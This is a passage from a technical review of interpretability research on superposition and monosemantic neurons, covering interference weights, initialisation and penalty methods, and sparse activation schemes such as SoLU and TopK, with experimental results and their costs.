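The connections between layers can also stay superposed. Suppose the clean layer writes each feature back to the stream along that feature's arrow, and another clean layer reads it along the same arrow. The effective connection between two neurons is the dot product of the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction. The connection from A to A is 1, as intended. The connection from A to B is −½, but it should be 0 because the network only needs to pass each feature along. Six of the nine connections are unwanted like this one. No other choice of directions would remove all six, because connections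 through two dimensions form a table of rank at most 2, and the intended table, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, has rank 3.

### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers at Anthropic looked for such connections in a trained one-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. To get cleaner units than the model's 1,024 MLP neurons, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to find the effective connections, or virtual weights, among its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

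The connections from features to outputs alone form a 4,096 by 4,096 table, or about 16.8 million numbers. Altogether there are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Training can't set the virtual weights independently, so a change that improves one may make others worse.

For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting the token "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it increases the loss.

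The researchers scored virtual weights in two ways. The effectiveness of a weight is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here, a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, p is the model's probability for each token, and E is an average over text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. It approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

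When a weight w affects only token j, the formula becomes ½w²E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)], where s is the activity of the unit the weight comes from and pⱼ is the token's probability. With w = 2 and s = 1, the effectiveness is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50%, but only 0.002 for one with a probability of 0.1%. A large weight can have almost no effect if it boosts tokens that the rest of the model already makes very unlikely.

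A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful ones.

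Many virtual weights were nearly irrelevant. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss, initially 3.38 nats per token, by 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but the remaining 15% came to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original parameter count, made predictions much worse.

Helpfulness was measured for a random sample of 7,765 weights, because measuring it for every weight would have taken too much computation. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many had values too close to zero to be sure. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require keeping an estimated 2.43% of all the weights, or about 8 million, which is still nearly three times the number of parameters. Preserving 99% would require 13.6%, or about 45 million.

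The result comes from one very small model, and some of its transcoder features were still polysemantic. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would need fewer connections. But imperfect features can't explain the weight from "IN" to "utions", because that weight connects one token directly to another. Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so a connection that matters only on extremely rare inputs would look irrelevant. This seriously limits the use of pruning to look for rare, dangerous behaviour.

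A clean set of features therefore doesn't guarantee that the connections between them are free of interference. If training made every MLP neuron monosemantic, researchers might no longer need a transcoder, but the neurons would still pass information through the same narrow residual stream. Removing the interference would also require a wider stream, fewer features passing through it, or limits on the connections themselves.

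### What a fair test needs

Scores can vary even when the network hasn't changed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports five repeats of each standard evaluation on the same autoencoder. Sparse-probing scores varied by 0.3% or less. Another test checks whether removing a few units affects one concept without affecting others, and its scores varied by 16–39% in some settings. Repeating an evaluation doesn't help if it gives high scores for the wrong thing. Shi and colleagues describe an evaluation that ranked a dictionary of true features, with exactly correct values, below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

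A unit can also closely match a feature's direction without detecting the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows this with a toy model whose 22 represented features are known. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of them had a closely matching unit that never activated when the feature was present. In a well-trained one, this happened for 2 features. The usual cause in the well-trained case was a pair of features pointing in opposite directions. If the comparison ignores sign, one unit can match both, but it activates for only one of them. Researchers could still use that unit to push the output towards the other feature, but not to detect it.

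A convincing claim that training has reduced superposition should pass four checks:

1. Compare the altered network with an ordinary one that has the same loss. Otherwise the altered network may be easier to read only because it has learned less.
2. Compare it with an ordinary network of the same width, since extra dimensions reduce overlap without any special training. This usually has to be a separate network from the loss-matched one.
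3. Use more than one proxy, including one for the residual stream or the connections. Repeat the measurements over several training runs and include a network with random weights.
4. Change the supposedly clean units and check that the network's behaviour changes as predicted, on inputs that played no part in choosing those units.

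## Penalties and starting points that push towards or away from monosemantic neurons

Some neurons become polysemantic by chance during training. The network has enough neurons to give every feature its own, but two features end up on the same one because of the random starting weights. A better starting point might separate such features without raising the loss.

### Sharing by accident

Victor Lecomte and colleagues named this process incidental polysemanticity in 2024. Shi and colleagues explain that it occurs even in models with at least as many dimensions as features. Random starting weights can place several features close enough to the same neuron that training moves them all onto it. A sparsity penalty or noise during training can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

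A sparsity penalty can preserve polysemantic neurons because it favours using few neurons for each feature but doesn't discourage two features from using the same neuron. For example, if a feature's direction has length 1, its absolute entries add up to 1 when it lies along one neuron's axis and to about 1.41 when it is spread evenly over two. Penalising that sum pushes each feature towards a single neuron, even if that neuron already represents another feature.

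As a rough estimate, if each of 512 features settled on one of 1,024 neurons at random, about 39% of the features would share a neuron with another feature, while about 620 neurons would have no feature. It would take about 131,000 neurons to bring the expected number of pairs of features that share a neuron below one. Real training should do better, because sharing often raises the loss and training can then separate the features. Still, adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent accidental sharing.

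Other neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the seemingly unrelated inputs that activate a neuron can share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might be detecting the word itself.

### Starting with negative biases

To study the case where neurons are plentiful, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built a network with twice as many neurons as features. Each example starts as a list of 512 features, of which eight are active on average, at strengths between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compresses the list into 64 numbers, x. The network receives only x and has to recover all 512 strengths with one layer of 1,024 neurons:

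y = V·ReLU(Ux + b)

The input therefore holds 512 features in superposition, but there are enough neurons to separate them. The researchers tested each neuron on every feature in turn and called it monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to a majority of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases.

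This pattern suggested starting all the biases at about −1 instead of about 0. With biases that low, no neuron activates, so the weights receive no training signal. The researchers solved this by applying weight decay to the biases alone, which gradually moved them towards zero until neurons began to activate. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so that the finished network minimised the ordinary loss. Every learning rate they tried then produced a highly monosemantic network, with a loss as low as before or slightly lower.

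A negative bias helps here, as in the pentagon arrangement, because with a ReLU it sets small readings, which are usually interference, to zero. In the trained network, the output for a feature with one monosemantic neuron stayed close to zero until the feature's strength reached about 0.4. Above that, the output rose linearly but stayed below the true strength, because even a fairly large reading might be false.

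A second neuron for the same feature allows another bend in the line, so the output can rise steeply through the uncertain range and then follow the true strength closely above about 0.8. Making features four times rarer, which reduces interference, moved the two bends down to about 0.3 and 0.6.

The starting bias matters because training can reach any of several equally good solutions. A neuron with a strongly negative bias activates only on inputs that match its weights unusually well. Its first updates therefore probably come from a few features instead of hundreds, which would help it specialise.

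About 65 neurons remained polysemantic in each network with 64 input dimensions. There were 33 such neurons with 32 input dimensions, and 130 with 128. Together, a network's polysemantic neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised each output slightly, in proportion to the feature's strength. This improves the estimates because a feature with a weak reading may still be present. A linear function of 64 inputs has rank at most 64, so using many more neurons for it would gain nothing. The researchers could explain these neurons as a group, but they could not work out how the highly polysemantic networks reached the same loss.

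The best network trained with an ℓ1 penalty on the neurons' activations was about as monosemantic, but had a slightly higher loss. Both methods need tuning. Too strong a penalty harms performance on the task, and too weak a penalty leaves neurons polysemantic. If the biases decay too fast, they leave the useful range before the network has learned the features. This happened on a harder task, in which the network had to compute the absolute difference between two lists of features. Besides starting the biases at −1, the researchers had to slow the decay or use a high learning rate.

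The method also depends on few features being active at once. Monosemantic neurons became less common once about 16 features were active on average, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and almost disappeared at 128.

### More neurons, and what they cost

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. Starting with negative biases made no visible difference to the loss with 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly with 256 to 512, and lowered it with more than 512. Below 512, some features have to share a neuron or have none, but above 512 every feature can have its own, and separating the features seems to be the better solution.

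Language models probably have more features than neurons, so the smaller networks are the closer comparison. Their results are somewhat encouraging, since a large share of their neurons became monosemantic with little or no increase in loss. But no starting point can give each of 512 features its own neuron in a layer of 256.

Making the layer wide enough increases computation, which doubles when the number of neurons doubles because each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections in a fixed random pattern. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. A random pattern may remove a neuron's connection to the one output it should control, so this result is weak evidence about methods that let training choose which connections to keep.

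The result doesn't depend on the output having a separate place for every feature, which could have favoured monosemantic neurons. When the researchers trained another network to produce a second random compression of the features, again into 64 numbers, it also developed roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

In all these networks, the method changes how features line up with neurons inside a wide layer. The compressed input still holds 512 features in 64 dimensions, with the same overlaps. If the method worked in a transformer, it could make the MLP neurons much easier to interpret while leaving as much superposition in the residual stream as before.

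### Penalising overlap between tokens

Another approach is to add a term to the loss that penalises some measure of mixing:

L = L_task + λ·L_penalty

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. The result depends on what the penalty measures, and penalties described as reducing superposition can measure very different things.

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, penalised overlap between the vectors of different tokens in the same text. If hᵢ is the vector for token i and ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the overlap is

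Pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

One penalty averages √(Pᵢ/E) over the T tokens in a text, where E is the number of dimensions. It acts on the vectors after a learned mask has picked out the tokens that matter most for the task, so it mainly separates important words from the rest. A second penalty works in the opposite direction for related words. For each attention head, the part of an attention layer that decides which tokens to combine, it adds

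(1/T²) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(1 − Iᵢⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j and Iᵢⱼ is their overlap. This term falls when tokens that attend to each other have overlapping vectors.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the mask and moderate penalties raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.0% on SST-2, a set of short extracts, but lowered it from 80.1% to 78.5% on IMDB, which has full reviews. With the mask alone, accuracy was 72.6% on SST-2 and 78.4% on IMDB, so the moderate penalties barely affected it. Very strong penalties reduced accuracy on SST-2 to 63.0%.

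To test interpretability, Chang and colleagues deleted the 30% of tokens with the highest capacity, measured with a version of the formula from the toy models. On IMDB this lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. Deleting a random 30% lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, and deleting the highest-capacity tokens in the ordinary model lowered it by 3.5. After training with the penalties, capacity was a good indicator of which words the classifier needed.

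That could help someone explain a particular classification, but it doesn't show that any neuron became monosemantic. The method changes the spacing of token vectors within one text and, by design, increases some overlaps. Two tokens can have perpendicular vectors even if every neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated features.

### Rewarding neurons that respond to similar images

Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, aimed at individual units more directly. They used an existing score that is high when all the images that activate a unit resemble each other. A separate, frozen image model supplies a vector hᵢ of length 1 for each image, and the similarity of two images is sᵢⱼ = hᵢ·hⱼ. If aᵢ is the unit's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

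score = Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢaⱼ

The penalty is 1 minus the average score of the active units. Suppose a unit responds at full strength to three photographs, two of polar bears and one of a shoe. The bear photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the shoe. The unit's score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37. If it stops responding to the shoe, its score rises to 0.9.

Comparing every pair of images would make training very slow, but the numerator can be rewritten as

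½(‖Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ‖² − Σᵢ aᵢ²)

The squared length of the summed vectors includes every pairwise product, so one pass through the images is enough. For 65,536 images, this cut the calculation from 1,516 seconds to 1.2 seconds.

Most of the experiments added the penalty to sparse autoencoders. For one design trained on the activations of CLIP, a model that links images with text, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.51, while the variance explained fell only from 78.6% to 78.1%. The gains were larger for an image classifier, but reconstruction accuracy also fell more.

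Changing the image models themselves was harder. When the researchers applied the penalty directly while fine-tuning (continuing to train a finished model), the model overfitted to a fixed subset of the images that kept its score high. They therefore inserted an extra linear layer just before the classifier and applied the penalty there. In one pair of units they compared, the unit trained without the penalty activated on 2,837 images, while the unit trained with it activated on only 73, which looked alike.

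The ImageNet results suggest that the penalty did little harm to accuracy, but they don't clearly support Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' claim that it consistently improved accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 80.34% without the penalty and 80.29%, 80.25%, 80.31% and 80.93% as the penalty increased. Only the strongest setting beat the baseline, by 0.6 points, and there were no repeated runs to show how much of that gain was due to chance.

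The penalty aligns units with groups of similar images and makes them activate less often, but only in the added layer. The score also depends on which images the frozen model treats as similar. A unit that responds only to the colour red might be monosemantic and still score badly, because red cars and red flowers have little else in common.

### Making neighbouring neurons alike

The topographic penalty that Ranka and colleagues tested doesn't measure monosemanticity at all. It arranges the units of a layer on a grid and adds

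α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

to the loss, where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours and wᵢ is the list of weights for unit i. Neighbouring units therefore end up with similar weights, a little like neighbouring cells in the visual cortex. The researchers applied it to the output weights of the attention layers in an image transformer.

In the earlier causal test, the full-strength penalty raised the ratio from 1.68 to 2.79 but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. A penalty a tenth as strong raised the ratio to 2.27 with no loss of accuracy, which looks like a better tradeoff. In a smaller, four-layer transformer, the ratio never exceeded 1.42, but the researchers trained that model only once at each setting, and it differed from the larger one in several ways.

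With the penalty at full strength, the 16 units most active for a class were on average 9.9 steps apart on the grid. This was only slightly closer than in the ordinary model or among units picked at random, where the average was 10.6. The penalty concentrated influence in fewer units much more than it gathered those units together.

The neurons' class selectivity hardly changed, which is not surprising because a polysemantic neuron surrounded by similar polysemantic neurons satisfies this penalty. There is also little sign that superposition fell. The number of active autoencoder units dropped by 11%, but the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the activations' variance dropped by 15%, from 167 to 142. The network may have represented fewer features in a smaller space, with about as much superposition as before.

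### Do monosemantic neurons help or hurt performance?

None of these experiments shows a large drop in performance, but they involve toy networks and classifiers. Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons improve performance in other models.

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed suppressing monosemantic neurons. Neurons in larger language models seem to be less monosemantic, and the researchers suggested that this was one reason larger models perform better. They tested the idea by fine-tuning models with up to 88 million parameters while suppressing at most 100 neurons in a layer.

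Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, extended the method to training from scratch, using Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They score an activation z by its distance from the neuron's average:

φ = (z − z̄)²/S²

Here z̄ is the average and S² is the variance, so φ is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. For activations in roughly the top 2% of scores, the training loss includes an extra term, log(z − z̄)², which pushes them back towards the average. The researchers chose 2% to limit the share of suppressed activations that came from outside a neuron's main feature. They applied the penalty to two middle layers and trained for a tenth of the usual number of steps.

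The altered models beat ordinary ones in 17 of 18 comparisons, covering three sets of questions, three model sizes, and prompts with and without worked examples. The average improvement ranged from 1.0% to 4.7% of the ordinary model's score. At 2.8 billion parameters, without worked examples, the average score rose from 56.4% to 57.5% correct.

These gains are weak evidence that monosemantic neurons are harmful. The main results have no error bars, and dropout did exactly as well on average when models with 410 million parameters were tested without worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, one of the three test sets, every model scored below 25%, which is roughly the score expected from guessing because nearly all the questions have four options. Improvements there may not reflect real ability.

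The score is a bigger problem, because it measures how unusual an activation is. If a neuron has the value 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, then φ = (1 − p)/p when it is active. A neuron active on 1% of inputs therefore scores 99, whether those inputs all contain the same feature or half contain one feature and half another. Wang and colleagues checked that neurons known to detect a single feature, such as Python code, score highly when that feature is present. This shows the method will suppress such neurons, but it will also suppress polysemantic neurons that are rarely active.

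The penalty also acts on the outputs of whole transformer blocks. These are entries in the residual stream, so there is no particular reason to expect each one to represent a single feature. The penalty might have helped simply by limiting extreme activations.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) recommends encouraging monosemanticity instead. It tested a penalty on correlations between activations during preference tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. The penalty made the activations more varied, increased the model's preference for the better answers, and improved alignment performance on three datasets. The paper also found no clear relationship between model size and monosemanticity, which weakens the original reason for suppressing monosemantic neurons.

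However, uncorrelated neurons can still be polysemantic. In the earlier example of two features whose arrows turn by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the neurons are uncorrelated if the features are independent and vary equally. Yan and colleagues have good evidence that their penalty helped preference tuning, but much weaker evidence that monosemantic neurons were the reason.

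### Clean data and noisy data

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to reconcile some of these findings. They trained image models by contrastive learning, which makes a network's outputs similar for two altered copies of one image and different for different images. In the monosemantic version, a ReLU kept the outputs at or above zero. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs, using some deliberately wrong labels.

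| Training labels | Ordinary, ImageNet-100 | Monosemantic, ImageNet-100 | Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | Monosemantic, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66.8% | 66.8% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| 30% wrong | 60.1% | 63.8% | 52.1% | 52.7% |
| 60% wrong | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| 90% wrong | 34.5% | 48.1% | 35.4% | 45.0% |

With correct labels, the monosemantic version did equally well on one dataset and 1.8 points worse on the other. Its advantage was greatest when most of the labels were wrong. It also did better when the researchers added noise to the images, or fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the training data. In the fine-tuning test, it scored lower on the training images (83.6% against 88.5%) but higher on new images (52.9% against 49.2%). The constraint seems to make it harder for a network to memorise chance patterns in its training data.

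The constrained network's outputs are monosemantic only relative to those of the ordinary network. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, the most common class made up an average of 12.3% of the images that activated each output of the constrained network, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary network, which is no better than chance. The ReLU also makes fewer outputs active at once, so the benefit might come from sparse activations rather than from outputs with clearer meanings.

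Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat with a method that made its weight updates sparse. On film-review classification, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 92.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model's score for harmful answers was less than half as high. On general instructions, harmfulness was almost the same. The researchers used the share of zero activations as a stand-in for monosemanticity in these tests.

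Their toy model, which has 40 features in 20 dimensions, varies superposition directly. A classifier that used the superposed representation was right 58% of the time on clean data, compared with 50% for one that kept only 20 features. With 90% of the labels wrong, the superposed version fell to 26% and the other to 31%. Superposition preserved more information, which helped on clean data, but it also gave the classifier more ways to fit noise. The features in this model were active 80% of the time, far more often than most features of language, so the effect may be a different size in language models.

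The table compares the three lines of work.

| Study | Models and task | What it treats as monosemantic | Push | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, short training from scratch | Unusually large activations | Away | 1.0–4.7% better on question sets |
| Yan and colleagues | Language models, preference tuning | Sparse, uncorrelated activations | Towards | Better alignment on three datasets |
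| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly image classifiers | Activating images share a class | Towards | Level or slightly worse on clean data, much better with noise |

These findings mostly don't conflict. A constraint that limits memorisation could help a classifier with few or unreliable labels and still hinder a language model that has to learn many rare facts from a huge amount of text. Wang's and Yan's groups disagree about whether larger models are less monosemantic, but they used different measures, and neither measure tests whether a neuron's inputs share a meaning.

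A direct test would train the same language model with the same penalty, pushing towards monosemantic neurons in some runs and away from them in others, then compare loss on ordinary text and performance after fine-tuning on noisy data. Without such a test, the results don't justify expecting monosemantic neurons to help or hurt performance in general. They are even weaker evidence about how much performance is lost by removing superposition, because only Zhang and colleagues' toy experiment changed the number of features sharing a space.

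### Splitting neurons after training

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) splits the neurons that are still polysemantic in QPM, an image classifier with a deliberately simple last layer. QPM represents each class by at most five features, all with a weight of 1, so a person can see which features led to a prediction. On ImageNet, however, each feature is used for about 100 classes on average. A single visual property shared by that many classes is hard to find, so the network often learns a feature that responds to any of several properties instead.

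Norrenbrock and colleagues describe this as polysemanticity without superposition, because the last layer uses each feature separately instead of combining many overlapping directions. If two concepts activate the same feature in the same way, that feature's value alone also can't distinguish them, so they would fail the recovery condition in Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition.

The method separates the concepts using activity in earlier layers. For each feature, it takes correctly classified training images and records how much of each earlier channel was active. It reduces each image's record to a single number, chosen to separate the classes, and looks for clusters in these numbers. A statistical criterion sets the number of clusters. Each cluster becomes a new concept, and each class keeps only the concepts that its images commonly show.

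To test MonoQPM on a case where the right answer was fairly clear, the researchers trained a classifier on a mixture of bird and car photographs. The classifier used some features for both birds and cars. MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in each of those features, without information about which dataset an image came from.

They also measured whether the split improved predictions. The method never changes the classifier's first choice, so they looked at its list of plausible classes, which a standard procedure can make long enough to include the correct class at a chosen rate. A feature that responds to both gulls and cars raises both scores, which makes the lists longer than necessary. On ImageNet, splitting the features cut the average list to 66% of its former length while still including the correct class 88% of the time.

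The method adds units to the last layer and keeps the original network frozen. The result is good evidence that the original features combined concepts that the network could distinguish elsewhere. It isn't evidence that a network can learn cleaner features without performing worse, because freezing the network keeps its top prediction from getting worse.

It also decides which concept is present in a new image based on which class already has the highest score. If the classifier mistakes a car for a gull, the explanation will name the gull concept. Someone checking the classifier would see a clear reason for its answer, but that reason might not be what produced the answer.

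## Making few neurons active at once

Another way to push neurons to specialise is to limit how many can be active on each token. In the earlier example of a mixed layer, every feature activated two of the three neurons, and the next weights identified the feature by comparing the neurons' activations. If only one neuron could be active at a time, that comparison would be impossible, and the simplest way to distinguish the features would be to give each its own neuron. That requires enough neurons, so a sparser layer usually has to be wider too.

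### Why sparsity needs width

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which only one neuron in a layer can be active at a time. This rules out superposition among the neurons, but many of them were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a layer that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron is better. (With squared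 error, the two arrangements tie at ½.)

Adding neurons changes the result. With three neurons, A, B and C can each have their own, and D is represented by all three being inactive. This gives zero loss, which is impossible when features share a neuron.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model. This seems right for layers of ordinary width, because language models probably have far more useful features than neurons, but it is less clear for much wider layers. Allowing several neurons to be active at once also leaves room for features to share neurons. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 8 active neurons from 8,192, and a network could use these combinations to represent features. Only experiments can show how much trained networks do this.

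### Softmax linear units

The first serious attempt to apply the idea to language models used a softer limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction comes from the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Large activations therefore suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

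The function also shrinks features that lie along a single neuron less than features spread over several. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. The function turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, so a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of its strength.

On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU removed this performance loss. SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. They did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

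The researchers compared neurons by looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated each one, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 sampled from each model, which could easily be chance.

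The layer normalisation step casts doubt on what the improvement means. It subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by the standard deviation, so if SoLU shrinks a whole list to a quarter of its size, the normalisation reverses this. The softmax's denominator cancels completely:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A feature spread over many neurons can therefore pass through SoLU as a set of small activations, which the normalisation then scales up. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. In this informal, unblinded check, unrelated examples were much more common among weak activations after the normalisation than before it.

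Performance recovered when the network could again spread features over several neurons, which the researchers took as circumstantial evidence for superposition. They later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many others when weakly active. SoLU probably gave more neurons a dominant feature, but there is little reason to think that fewer features shared the layer.

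### Exactly eight active neurons

The TopK rule used in some autoencoders is stricter. It sets everything below a layer's K largest activations to exactly zero, so the other neurons can't pass on any small activations. Korznikov and colleagues built their Sparse Transformer, the children's-story model used in the earlier test of autoencoders and transcoders, with this rule. Each MLP layer computes

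MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers trained 35 versions, using seven widths and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). The width M, which is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, ranged from 1 to 64. They chose M = 32 and K = 8 for the main experiments, so 8 of 8,192 neurons are active in each layer on each token.

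They scored 100 random neurons by automated interpretation, using the detection test with 20 new passages per neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. The table compares the sparse model with two dense ones, which had no limit on active neurons. The weight and multiplication counts follow from the matrix sizes, assuming the sparse layer skips inactive neurons when it computes its output.

| Model | Neurons per layer | MLP weights per layer | Multiplications per token and layer | Interpretation score |
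|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss (M = 4) | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width (M = 32) | 8,192 | 4.2 million | 4.2 million | 0.667 |
| Sparse (M = 32, K = 8) | 8,192 | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 0.866 |

This is a better test than most because it includes both a loss-matched and a width-matched comparison. Widening the dense model eightfold raised the score by only 0.06, so width alone evidently does little to make neurons specialise. The TopK rule added another 0.20, well outside the margins of error.

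The score still reflects weak activations very little, because the test sampled active passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron. One neuron in the fourth layer is most active on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something strange – a lit firework". It is also active, at about a tenth of its peak strength, on "that" in "she heard that" and on "It" in "It was foolish". TopK removes the small activations of neurons outside the top eight, but a neuron among the eight can still be weakly active for unrelated reasons.

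The researchers also looked for small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With all MLP neurons except a chosen 11 set to zero, it kept 96% of that probability. Setting only those 11 to zero cut the probability by about 80%, while setting 11 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Over 16 such prompts, the median circuit needed 12 of the model's 40,960 neurons to reach 95% of the full model's probability. One prompt needed 49, and another didn't reach 95% even with 50.

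These circuits are small enough to read, but they leave out part of the computation because they contain only MLP neurons and the attention layers run in full. Other parts of the model can also largely replace some circuits. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", yet the model kept 91% of its probability for that word when they were removed. All the prompts had an easy next word, with a probability above 80%. Without the same search on a dense model, it is hard to know how much the TopK rule contributed.

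### Two prices for sparsity

The final losses of the 35 models roughly follow the formula

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons, K, lowers it by about 1%. To keep the loss constant as K falls, the width has to grow in proportion to 1/K^0.4. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times the width.

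That increase in width is for making an already sparse model sparser. Replacing an ordinary dense model takes a larger increase. The sparse model with M = 32 only matched the loss of a dense model with M = 4, so it needed eight times the width. The formula predicts a similar increase of 6.8 times if all 1,024 neurons in the dense model count as active, which means K falls by a factor of 128.

The factor of 2.3 is uncertain because it comes from small differences in loss. The formula predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main sparse model, but the actual loss was 1.466. An error of that size is equivalent to changing the width by a factor of about 1.6. All the models also used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the losses vary by chance.

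Making the MLP layer eight times as wide multiplies its parameters by eight, but its computation by only about four compared with the dense layer. The wider layer has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest, but then needs only those eight neurons' output weights. In a standard transformer, where the MLP layers hold roughly two-thirds of the weights, the same factors would multiply the size of the whole model by about 5.7 and its computation by about 3.

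Nobody knows whether these factors would hold for a large language model. Children's stories use a small vocabulary and simple ideas, so 8,192 neurons may be enough for most of the features that matter. General text has many more rare features, so the necessary width could be much greater.

Very wide, sparse layers also have more dead neurons, meaning neurons that are almost never active. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons were dead. With twice the width and the same K, 22.9% were dead, even though the researchers restarted inactive neurons every thousand steps.

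Sparsity without extra width has a cost too. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, trained a model called CRATE, which is about the size of GPT-2 and has the usual four neurons per dimension. In place of each MLP layer, it runs two rounds of a sparse-recovery procedure:

a ← ReLU(a − ηDᵀ(Da − z) − ηλ)

Here z is the incoming activation, D is a learned dictionary, a is the code (which starts at zero), and η is the step size. Each round revises the code and uses the constant ηλ to set small entries to zero. Neuron interpretability scores were up to 103% higher than GPT-2's, but the model was worse at predicting the next token. Bai and Ma link this to the sparsity.

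### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

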